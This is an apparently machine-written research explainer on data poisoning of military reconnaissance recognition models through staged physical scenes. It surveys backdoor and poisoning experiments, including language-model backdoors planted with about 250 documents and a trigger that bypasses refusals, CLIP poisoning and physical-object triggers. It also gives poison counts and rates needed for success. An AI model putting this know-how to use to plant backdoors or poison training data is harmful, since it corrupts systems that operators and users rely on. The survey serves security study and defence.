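# How much of an enemy's reconnaissance data an adversary must control to poison models trained on it

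## Poisoning a model through the scenes its sensors record

Data poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning model by altering some of the examples it is trained on. The people who later rely on the model may see no sign that anything is wrong.

Armed forces use image-recognition models to find and identify aircraft, ships and vehicles in reconnaissance pictures. The American Project Maven began with full-motion video in 2017, as Strom (2021), a Marine Corps major, recounts in *Negative, suppression is VOID*. A model for this work has to learn what the opponent's equipment looks like, and the obvious source of examples is the reconnaissance itself. But the opponent arranged much of what those pictures show, including which aircraft stood in the open, what stood beside them, and whether some were decoys.

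### How a model learns from pictures

The usual method is supervised learning. People collect pictures, mark the objects in them and give each object a label, such as "tanker aircraft" or "fuel truck". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's answers agree with the labels as well as possible. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes this as minimising a loss function, which measures the disagreement between answers and labels. For N labelled examples, the algorithm looks for the parameters θ that make

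L(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N; θ), y_N)]

as small as it can. Here x is a picture, y its label, f(x; θ) the model's answer, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer.

The training loss does not account for why an object was where it was. If every tanker aircraft in the training pictures has a yellow trailer next to it, the trailer predicts the label as well as the wings do, and the trained model may well depend on the trailer. Each of the N training examples has the same weight, 1/N, in the loss, whether it is poisoned or honest.

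Before deployment, the developers test the model on pictures they held back from training. They typically split one collection into two parts, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, and treat a good score on the test part as grounds for trusting the model with new data. Developers who lack the computing power to train a model from scratch can fine-tune one that somebody else has trained, which means training it a little further on a smaller set. The size of that set matters because fifty poisoned pictures are 1% of five thousand but only 0.001% of five million.

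### From the scene to the training set

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper from the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, describes how an adversary can poison data by changing the things it records. Even if the camera is sound and the archive secure, the pictures can still mislead a model that learns from them. In one of the paper's examples, a military trains a system to detect enemy aircraft, and the enemy wants certain aircraft to go unrecognised. Changing the scene is also physically possible for an outsider, whereas RAND, the American research organisation, considers it unlikely that an adversary could inject noise directly into a remote sensor.

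A staged scene affects a model only if it gets through every step from collection to training. A sensor has to image it, which depends on where and when the other side points its satellites and drones. The picture has to stay in storage, somebody has to select it for the training set, and a labeller has to mark and name the objects in it. Finally, a training run has to use the labelled picture, which must therefore arrive before the cut-off date for that version of the model. The opponent has to allow for losses along the way that it probably cannot observe.

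No public source appears to confirm that an opponent has poisoned a military recognition model through the scenes its sensors record. Other kinds of poisoning have happened. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive language from the people who talked to it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of the memorandum's four leading cases involves a staged scene. They are Tay, manipulated web datasets, a Russian-linked network of websites and a study of corrupted medical data on the drug warfarin. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, only argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' AI systems. The apparent lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence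 either way, since an attacker would want to keep a success secret and a victim might never notice it.

### Why camouflage is a different problem

Camouflage, decoys and unusual paint can also fool a recognition model. Specialists call this evasion. In NIST's definitions, poisoning happens while the model is learning, whereas evasion changes the inputs to a model that has already been deployed. A net over a tank hides only that tank and doesn't change the model, so the next tank needs its own net. A poisoned model has the same fault wherever the military uses it, at least until somebody retrains it on better data.

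Strom's thesis gives the example of a system that learns to recognise battlefield vehicles from open-source pictures. An opponent could seed those sources with modified pictures that carry correct labels, or it could change the camouflage or silhouette of the vehicles it sends into the field. Strom also compared the two kinds of attack on simulated data, giving the attacker full knowledge of a simple linear classifier. When the attacker could use only one poisoned example, the necessary change was on average about 165 times as large as the change that pushed the target itself across the classifier's boundary. The simulated data were two-dimensional clusters of points, which are much simpler than aerial photographs, and a limit of one poisoned example is severe. Still, it seems plausible that moving the boundary is harder than getting one object across it.

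Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military studies of evasion in this sense, using decoys and deceptive signatures against AI-aided recognition. The same decoy can also poison training data. A dummy aircraft that draws a missile is a case of evasion, but if a satellite photographs the dummy and the image later enters a training set labeled as the real aircraft, it also poisons the data, even if nobody planned it.

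### Three things an opponent might want

The crudest poisoning attack aims to reduce a model's accuracy in general. NIST calls this an availability attack. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier of dogs and parrots. The attacker swaps the labels on some of the training pictures, which shifts the boundary between the two classes and raises the overall error rate. Such an attack has to affect the model on most of its inputs, so it typically needs broader access to the data than a narrower attack does, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NIST adds that the damage usually shows up in ordinary performance measurements. This looks like the least promising choice for an opponent who can only alter the appearance of its own airfields.

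A targeted attack aims to make a model err on one chosen object while leaving the rest of its performance intact. In the dog-and-parrot case, the model labels one particular dog a parrot but classifies almost everything else correctly. The target in such an experiment can be a single picture, whereas a reconnaissance model processes many images of the same physical object from different angles. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) studies this harder case, with changes in viewpoint, background and lighting. A military opponent may want errors on every aircraft of one type, which is called subpopulation poisoning. NIST describes the number of poisoned examples this requires as small but proportional to the size of the subpopulation, so the attack needs more of them if the aircraft is common in the training set.

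The remaining aim is a backdoor, a learned fault that appears only when a chosen pattern or object, the trigger, is present. In a well-known demonstration, a yellow sticker made a traffic-sign classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Tests on ordinary pictures, which lack the trigger, do not expose the fault. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later test data. An adversary who stages scenes must therefore put the trigger in front of the sensors during collection and again when they want the model to fail, perhaps years later.

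Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, weigh these options for military object detectors in *AutoDetect*. A detector has to locate objects as well as name them, so an attacker can aim for a wrong name, a wrong position, a flood of false detections or no detection at all. They single out a backdoor with a physical patch as a scenario that might work, because a model that failed on a whole class with no trigger present would attract notice during extensive testing. (Their own patch attack succeeded only after they had poisoned a substantial portion of the data.)

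The point about testing assumes clean test pictures, and I see the weak spot there.

If the developers draw their training and test sets from the same reconnaissance archive, staged scenes appear in both, and a model that has learned the false pattern scores well on the test set. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen.

### Who writes the label

In a dirty-label attack the attacker also falsifies the label, while in a clean-label attack the label looks correct to the labeller. When an opponent only stages scenes, an analyst on the other side writes the labels.

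Much of the experimental evidence does not apply under this restriction. The patch attack that Liezenga and colleagues adapted is a dirty-label method. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), people wore real objects as triggers, but the experimenters gave those pictures a false label. According to *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), all existing backdoor attacks with physical objects were dirty-label. The clean-label alternative in that paper still requires access to the training set, so that the attacker can add small computed changes to some of the pictures. NIST regards clean-label attacks as more realistic but notes that they typically need more poisoned examples. Dirty-label experiments therefore probably understate how much data an opponent who can only stage scenes would need to poison.

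The adversary can still influence the label indirectly. An honest analyst will label a good enough dummy aircraft as the real one. The label is then false, but the attack counts as clean-label because the adversary did not write the label and the analyst sees nothing wrong with it.

The adversary doesn't need dummies either. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, a catalogue entry on attacks against space systems, lists biased sampling as a form of poisoning. A physical equivalent would be to let the other side see a certain bomber only when it is parked beside one kind of shelter. Every picture would be genuine and correctly labelled, but the set as a whole would still mislead a model trained on it.

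The closest experiment to this situation took place in a driving simulator. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, retrained a traffic-light classifier in a new town where the attacker controlled only electronic billboards near the lights. During training, the billboards showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. A human labelled every light correctly. When the attacker later changed which animal went with which colour, the classifier made many more mistakes because it had come to rely partly on the animals.

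### What "how much" can mean

Suppose a training set holds 100,000 labelled objects, 400 of them examples of one aircraft type, and an opponent has poisoned 40 of those 400. The poison count is 40, the poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the whole set) is 0.04%, and the class share (the poisoned share of that aircraft type's examples) is 10%. The poisoning rate alone makes the attack look negligible, even though the opponent has poisoned a tenth of the examples the model learns this aircraft from.

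The measures can also change independently. If the developers add another 100,000 objects of other types, the poisoning rate halves to 0.02%, but the count and the class share don't change. If they instead add 400 clean examples of the same aircraft, the class share drops to 5% and the poisoning rate hardly changes. Developers also sometimes show a model rare types more often than they occur in the data, which gives the 40 poisoned examples more weight in the loss than their 0.04% share would.

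None of these figures measures how much staging the opponent had to do. Forty poisoned objects could be forty dummy aircraft, each photographed once, or forty parked on one crowded apron in a single satellite image. They could also be one dummy in forty frames of drone video, which a camera records in a couple of seconds. The video takes by far the least work to stage, but it probably does less harm than the others. Its frames share a background, angle and light, so the model may learn that patch of concrete and little about the aircraft, and an engineer who removes near-duplicates could cut the forty frames to one.

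Patel and colleagues counted their poison by site. With billboards at 3 of the town's 37 traffic lights, accuracy under attack fell to 77%, compared with 98.25% for a classifier retrained without poison. The retraining set held 37,200 pictures, an average of about 1,000 per light. If the car recorded every light equally often, those three sites would have supplied about 3,000 poisoned pictures, or 8% of the set.

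## How many altered examples poisoning experiments have needed

Most published poisoning experiments give the attacker more control over the training data than an opponent using dummies and parked trailers would have. The experimenters edit the training files directly, usually write the labels too, and can be certain that every edited file will reach the training run.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

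In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or roughly 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. For the two smallest sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

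Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

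Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, yet the same number of documents sufficed. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the number needed could have risen with model size, for example from 110 to 240, without changing the results.

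Further tests checked whether anything besides the number of poisoned examples mattered. Models train on data in small groups called batches and adjust their parameters after each one. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often those batches came, so the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more of them when they were packed very densely into batches, perhaps because the model then adjusted its parameters fewer times for the same number of poisoned examples. The team also started from three different points in Pythia's original training, one almost at the end, and each time about four fully poisoned batches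 were enough.

The count dominated in fine-tuning as well. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones it took. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The equivalent poisoning rate fell from 5–9% to 0.05–0.09%. A formula that the team fitted to these runs is

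attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

for n examples in total, β of them poisoned. By this formula, a set a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success. The formula's level is off, since it puts 80% success at 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000, well below what the runs needed, and the team warns that other formulas could fit about as well. The very weak dependence on n is the part to keep.

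Training settings mattered more than the size of the set. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An outsider would not normally know the learning rate.

Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been added. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor, 100 corrective examples, German questions with English answers, cut the success rate to below 30%. But those examples targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, which a defender may be unable to guess. The backdoor would also not fade this way for a developer who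 retrains from scratch on a growing archive, because each run includes the poisoned files again.

### Image classifiers

Experiments on images mostly use far smaller models and datasets. A common choice is CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, poisoned 20 of those pictures, or 0.04%. They stamped a small patch on each one, changed its label to a class of their choice and trained a standard network on the resulting dataset. When the 20 pictures were drawn at random, the attack success rate, which is the share of patched test pictures that the model put into the attacker's class, averaged 81%. It averaged 98% when the pictures were chosen to cover the dataset's variety. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94% in both cases, the same as without poison.

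On Imagenette, a set of about 9,400 larger photographs, poisoning 23 random pictures gave a 68% success rate, with wide differences between runs, and poisoning 23 well-chosen ones gave 96%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures, 150 poisoned pictures gave 84% when chosen at random and 94% when well chosen. A faint pattern blended over the whole picture also worked as a trigger, typically somewhat better than the patch when the team chose the pictures at random. Success also depended on the attacker's target class, and with random pictures it dropped to about 45% for one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

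The figures for randomly chosen examples seem the better guide for reconnaissance. An opponent can vary its scenes by season, angle and neighbouring objects, but it can't look through the other side's archive and pick the best pictures to alter. Even these figures come from experiments in which the altered examples had false labels.

Poisoning rates from different papers are easy to misread because they may be shares of one class or of the whole training set. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), for example, uses "poison rate" for the share of a class. Yang and colleagues relabelled 150 Tiny-ImageNet pictures, only 0.15% of the training set, but adding them to a class of 500 made them 23% of the enlarged class. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned share of the class was 0.4%.

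Once a backdoor works, adding more poisoned examples raises its success rate only slightly. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures gave 91.8% success and 500 gave 98.4%, although three defences cut success to between 19% and 35% over the same range. Many experiments start well above the minimum, so they show that an amount is sufficient but not that it is necessary. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of image backdoors, tested rates from 0.5% to 2%, or 500 to 2,000 pictures on Tiny-ImageNet.

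### When the label has to look right

Clean-label attacks, the closer match for staged scenes, tend to come with higher counts and more conditions.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-ran several well-known attacks on CIFAR-10 under common conditions. One clean-label backdoor used 500 poisoned pictures, 1% of the training set, and succeeded 86% of the time. Another used 800 and succeeded 69% of the time, but its success rate fell to as little as 18% when the team switched to ResNet-18, a more widely used network. They also found some supposedly clean pictures were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat that an analyst might well have thrown out.

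*One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports a lower count. The attack exploits developers' practice of shrinking pictures before training. The labeller sees one person in the full-size poisoned picture, but the shrunken version shows somebody else. The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time with 30 such pictures among 4,921 photographs of faces (0.61%). The class under attack had only 90 pictures, so the number of poisoned pictures was large relative to it. The attack also depends on computing exact pixel values, which an adversary could not control by arranging objects on an airfield.

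The poisoning rate an attack needs can depend heavily on the dataset. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports a clean-label attack with a success rate close to 100% on film reviews at a poisoning rate of 1–2%. On a hate-speech dataset, the same method had no success at 0.5% and reached only about 60% at 10%.

### Detectors and satellite images

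The published rates for object detectors are much higher. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) attacked two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using a small chessboard pattern as the trigger. They also altered the labels by adding, renaming or deleting the boxes that mark objects.

The easiest goal was to make the detector report a person where there was only a trigger. This worked more than 95% of the time with 10% of the training pictures poisoned. Making the detector give a neighbouring object the wrong name took 30% and worked 59% to 88% of the time. Using one trigger to rename every object in the picture also took 30% and worked 47% to 76% of the time. Making a person vanish took 20% and worked 55% to 80% of the time. The standard PASCAL VOC 2007 training split has 5,011 pictures, so if the experiments used it, 10% would be about 500 pictures and 30% about 1,500.

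The vanishing attack is probably the most useful one for hiding aircraft, but a shortage of examples weakened it. When Chan and colleagues tried it on sheep, which are much rarer in the data than people, they could poison only 1% of the pictures, and success dropped to 37%. The other attacks worked about as well with sheep as with people. An opponent may control every example of a rare aircraft type but still have too few to teach a detector to ignore it.

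Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned the poisoned detectors on a different, clean dataset. The attacks that created false objects still worked 92% to 94% of the time, and those that made people vanish worked 51% to 63% of the time. The renaming attacks worked only 14% to 18% of the time. A military that fine-tunes a downloaded detector on its own clean pictures might therefore remove only some of its backdoors.

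The reported poisoning rates don't establish that detectors need hundreds of times more poison than classifiers. Chan and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the poisoning rate, but they were showing that such attacks are possible, and the main rates they report are not minimums. The difference may still be partly real, because the TNO patch attack on a detector also needed a substantial portion of the data, and a detector has to learn how a trigger relates to one object among many.

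Better numbers would help most for satellite images. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) compared five backdoor methods on satellite and aerial pictures, covering both whole-scene and pixel-by-pixel classification. It fixed the poisoning rate at 30% throughout, so it doesn't show whether 3% or 0.3% would have been enough. In a dataset the size of UC Merced, a standard collection of 2,100 aerial pictures, 30% would be 630 pictures. In *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a review, Xu, Bai and colleagues report that UC Merced was one of the datasets used in the earliest backdoor tests on such imagery, and they describe research on these security questions as still in its infancy.

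### Models pre-trained on captioned pictures

Among image models, those that learn from captions have been poisoned with the smallest share of altered examples. CLIP, OpenAI's model of this type, learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the web, which nobody checked by hand. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. To classify a new picture, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

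Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained an open version of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned pictures. To plant a backdoor, they put a 16-by-16-pixel patch on 300 pictures, or 0.01% of the set, and gave them captions describing the target class. The attack succeeded about half the time. To make the model mislabel one chosen picture, they added three copies of it to the training set with misleading captions, and got the intended error in 40% of the trained models. On a set of 15 million pictures, 15 copies succeeded 20% of the time.

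The attacker varies the captions so that training will move the picture's embedding. Training can match a picture to a false caption by moving either the picture's embedding or the caption's, but when the same picture comes with many different captions, moving the picture's is simpler.

Later work has accepted these low rates and mostly studied defences. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tried to repair models trained with 1,500 poisoned pictures in the same 3-million set, or 0.05%. Researchers were still working on how to detect a backdoor in a finished vision-language model at the end of 2025, for example in *Assimilation Matters* (2025). *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack that leaves the pictures unaltered. The attacker gives the target label to pictures that already contain some ordinary concept, and that concept becomes the trigger. This is closer to a staged scene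 than a pasted patch is, but the attacker in that paper also writes the labels and runs the training.

A reconnaissance archive that pairs pictures with analysts' written reports would look a little like CLIP's training data, but the opponent would not be writing the captions. Many users also train their own small classifier on CLIP's embeddings, and Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor can fail in that classifier even when it works on CLIP's matching of images to phrases.

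### One wrong answer, or many

Attacks that target a single picture have needed the fewest poisoned examples. Besides the CLIP attack, which used three copies, Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced an attack in which five poisoned pictures caused the intended error 88% of the time. The developer in that test fine-tuned only the last layer of a network on 500 pictures, so the five were 1% of the set. The attacker changes the five pictures slightly so that they surround the target in the network's internal representation. A boundary that puts all five in their labelled class then tends to include the target too. A related attack used 50 poisoned pictures against a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 and worked 92% of the time.

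These attacks proved fragile. Developers routinely flip and crop training pictures at random, which is called data augmentation, and this alone cut success from 88% to 19% and from 92% to 51%. A military attacker also faces a more basic obstacle, because all of these methods start from the exact picture that the model is supposed to get wrong, and the reconnaissance image the attacker wants misread next year hasn't been taken yet.

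Lowering a model's general accuracy has taken many more altered examples. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training pictures (400, 800 and 1,600 pictures). The pictures were handwritten digits in one dataset and items of clothing in another. With 1,600 false labels, logistic regression's accuracy on the digits fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point in every test. Backdoors in the same models succeeded at least 97% of the time with no more than 400 altered pictures, usually with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

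These are simple classifiers, not deep networks, and random mistakes are a weak attack because they partly cancel out. Carefully chosen mistakes would do more damage per picture. Some of the differences are also small enough to be noise in a test set of 2,000 pictures. On clothing, one model did slightly better with 20% false labels than with 10%. Still, the comparison fits the general pattern that making a model worse overall requires altering a percent or more of its training data.

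The table converts the rates into counts. Where a cell gives two success rates for Yang and colleagues, the lower one is for pictures drawn at random. The counts for *BadDet* are calculated assuming it used the standard training splits.

| Experiment | Aim | Poison count | Training set | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model | Backdoor | 250 | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after trigger |
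| Souly and colleagues, 600-million-parameter model | Backdoor | 250 | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning | Backdoor | 50–90 | 100,000 | 0.05–0.09% | Over 80% |
| Carlini and Terzis, captioned pictures | Backdoor | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | About 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 patch | Backdoor | 20 | 50,000 | 0.04% | 81% / 98% |
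| Yang and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet patch | Backdoor | 150 | 100,000 | 0.15% | 84% / 94% |
| Yang and colleagues, Imagenette patch | Backdoor | 23 | About 9,400 | 0.25% | 68% / 96% |
| OmClic, faces | Clean-label backdoor | 30 | 4,921 | 0.61% | 95% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 86% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Clean-label backdoor, hidden trigger | 800 | 50,000 | 1.6% | 69% |
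| Chan and colleagues, VOC 2007 | Backdoor, false objects | About 500 | 5,011 | 10% | 98% |
| Chan and colleagues, VOC 2007 | Backdoor, wrong names | About 1,500 | 5,011 | 30% | 76–88% |
| Chan and colleagues, VOC 2007 and 2012 | Backdoor, vanishing people | About 3,300 | 16,551 | 20% | 55–67% |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Backdoor | 400 | 8,000 | 5% | 97–100% |
| Carlini and Terzis, captioned pictures | Error on one picture | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
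| Schwarzschild and colleagues, last layer only | Error on one picture | 5 | 500 | 1% | 88%, or 19% with augmentation |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, whole network | Error on one picture | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 92%, or 51% with augmentation |
| Khan and Abusaqer | General loss of accuracy | 1,600 | 8,000 | 20% | 0.2 to 7 points lost |

### Count or rate

For the backdoors in the table, the poisoning rate ranges from 0.00016% to 30%, while the number of altered examples ranges from 20 to about 3,300. This suggests that the number needed varies less than the rate, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence. A proper test would keep the altered examples fixed and add clean data.

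Carlini and Terzis tested whether a fixed number of poisoned pictures keeps working as the training set grows. They held the number at 300 and increased the training set from 50,000 to 3 million, so the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. They measured the backdoor by how much more similar the model's embeddings were for two pictures with the trigger patch than for two ordinary pictures. The effect held across the whole range with 300 poisoned pictures, but with 75 it weakened once the set reached about 2 million. So in at least one type of image model, too, a fixed number of poisoned examples can keep working as the training set grows, provided the number is large enough to begin with.

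Schwarzschild and colleagues instead held the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the dataset, and success still varied. They concluded that a percentage is a poor basis for comparing attacks. It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated the fixed-count test with an object detector or with satellite images, the cases that matter here.

A rough calculation shows why the count might be what matters. Suppose training uses batches of b examples and a learning rate η. Each time the run comes to a poisoned example, that example moves the parameters by about η/b times its own gradient, the direction that would reduce its penalty. For P poisoned examples and E passes through the data, the total push towards the backdoor is then roughly

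P × E × (η/b) × g

where g is the typical size of that gradient. The number of clean examples does not appear. The clean examples don't push back directly either, because none of them contains the trigger. The formula also fits the finding that a lower learning rate calls for more poison. It leaves out the slow fading under clean training, which may be why 75 pictures were too few in the largest sets.

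Carlini and Terzis made 30 passes over their training data, so their 300 poisoned pictures appeared 9,000 times during training. Developers with very large datasets tend to make fewer passes, so the same number of poisoned pictures would probably have less effect.

The calculation no longer holds when clean examples contradict the poison. This is usually the case in an attack on general accuracy, where a false label on one digit competes with hundreds of correct labels on similar digits, so the poisoned share of the data matters. For the same reason, an attack on every aircraft of one type needs more poison when that type is common in the data. If a yellow trailer appears in the archive only next to tankers, few clean pictures contradict the link between them, and a fixed number of staged scenes might be enough. If the same trailers also stand beside bombers and fuel trucks at a hundred other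 airfields, those pictures weaken the link, and the opponent would need more staged scenes as the archive grows.

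## How much more is needed when the trigger is a real object

A digital trigger usually has the same pixel values in every poisoned picture, but a real object, such as a yellow trailer on an airfield, looks different from one picture to the next. Its colour changes with the sun and haze, its outline changes with the viewing angle, and snow or a wing may hide half of it. The model has to learn what these appearances have in common from the poisoned pictures, then recognise the trailer in conditions that none of them showed. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), adds that the harder a trigger is to notice, the more easily physical changes tend to break it.

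The loss can be severe. Qian, Ji and colleagues measured it in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), using computer-generated people in T-shirts printed with a face, the trigger meant to make a detector miss the wearer. With an ordinary backdoor, the detector missed the wearer in 92% of pictures from 2 metres away but only 17% from 7 metres. Turning the wearer by 30 degrees cut success from 92% to 21%, and very dim or very bright light cut it from 79% to below 10%. Each figure probably comes from just 24 pictures, since all are multiples of one twenty-fourth, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance.

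Distance matters less for a satellite, which images the ground from about the same height each time, but angle and light still change between overpasses. A drone's images vary in distance, angle and light.

### From metres to pixels

An object a metres long and b metres wide covers about

a × b / g²

pixels in an overhead picture, where g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, a trailer measuring 6 by 2.4 metres is 20 pixels long and 8 wide, or 160 pixels. At 3 metres it covers 1.6 pixels. A crate 3 metres square shrinks from 100 pixels to one. In practice the edges of the pixels rarely line up with those of the object, so at the coarser resolution the trailer becomes a faint yellow tint in a few pixels of concrete.

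The square patch that Carlini and Terzis used as a trigger had 256 pixels. An object would have to be 4.8 metres square to cover that many pixels at a resolution of 0.3 metres, and 48 metres square at 3 metres. A large parked vehicle could therefore work as a trigger in the sharper pictures. In the coarser ones, the opponent would need something the size of a building, such as a painted apron or several rows of vehicles. These sizes are underestimates, because haze and compression remove detail.

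An archive may also mix pictures of different resolutions. Qian and colleagues used edited pictures at a poisoning rate of 10%, and their attack succeeded 31% to 50% of the time when they pasted the trigger at one fixed size and 86% when they scaled it to each person. A real trailer is always in scale with its scene, but the training set shows it at a given resolution only if a sensor of that resolution photographed it and somebody included the picture.

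### Ten people and seven objects

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a University of Chicago study of face recognition, is the early benchmark for physical triggers. The team took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects. The objects were dot stickers, sunglasses, a bandana, white tape, clip-on earrings and two temporary tattoos. For each test, the researchers chose one object, labelled some of the photographs containing it with one volunteer's name, and fine-tuned a network already trained to recognise faces. In the main tests, they did not add the trigger to any picture digitally.

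Six of the seven objects worked. With the VGG16 network, success rose quickly with the poisoning rate and levelled off at 98% or more. The team concluded that an attacker has to control 15–25% of the training data. That would be a hopeless requirement for most opponents, but the training set was tiny. The team kept 80% of the 535 clean photographs for training, which is 428. With n clean pictures and a poisoning rate r, the number of poisoned ones is

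m = n × r / (1 − r)

so 15% means about 76 photographs and 25% about 143.

Those counts are modest, but all the poisoned photographs were labeled with one volunteer's name. That class had only about 43 honest photographs, so the poisoned ones made up about 64% to 77% of it. These results therefore don't show that a hundred staged scenes would be enough for an aircraft type with thousands of honest pictures.

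Further tests suggest that a smaller share of poison can be enough in a larger dataset. The team added the ten volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures and made one of those figures the target. Poison made up 25% of the volunteers' photographs but a smaller share of the whole set. The attack succeeded at least 85% of the time with five objects and 68% of the time with the white tape. With up to 500 people in the set, sunglasses and the bandana still worked more than 95% of the time.

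The team also tried a yellow smiley sticker on household objects such as mugs and backpacks. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10%, or possibly just above 5%, since the main text and the supplement give different rates. With 120 clean pictures for each of nine classes, that is between 45 and 120 poisoned photographs. One weakness of the test is that the network may have learned to recognise the surroundings in the poisoned photographs as well as the sticker. The researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings, while the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a public collection.

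### Why the earrings failed

With earrings as the trigger, the attack succeeded 69% of the time at a poisoning rate of 25%. Success reached 80% only at a poisoning rate of 40%, by which point the model's ordinary accuracy had fallen to 75%. The tattoos were about as small and worked well, so size does not explain the earrings' weaker results.

Earrings made a weaker trigger because they hang at the edge of the face, and a face recogniser relies mostly on the middle. When the team digitally moved the earrings to the centre of the face, their success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck cut their success rate from 99% to 81%. A trailer at the edge of an apron may fail as a trigger for the same reason, especially if the developers crop each training picture closely around the aircraft. An opponent can test its scenes on its own model, but it can't see how the other side crops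 its pictures.

A real object also resembles other objects, which can set off the backdoor by accident. More than half of 26 other accessories, mostly headbands, hats and scarves, set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. Without those three volunteers in the training set, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses set it off every time.

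The attacker can reduce these accidents by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects. This helped with the bandana but did not eliminate the problem. To do the same, someone staging scenes with the yellow trailer would also need to photograph red and white trailers beside other aircraft. The poison count does not include this extra work.

### Larger sets and existing photographs

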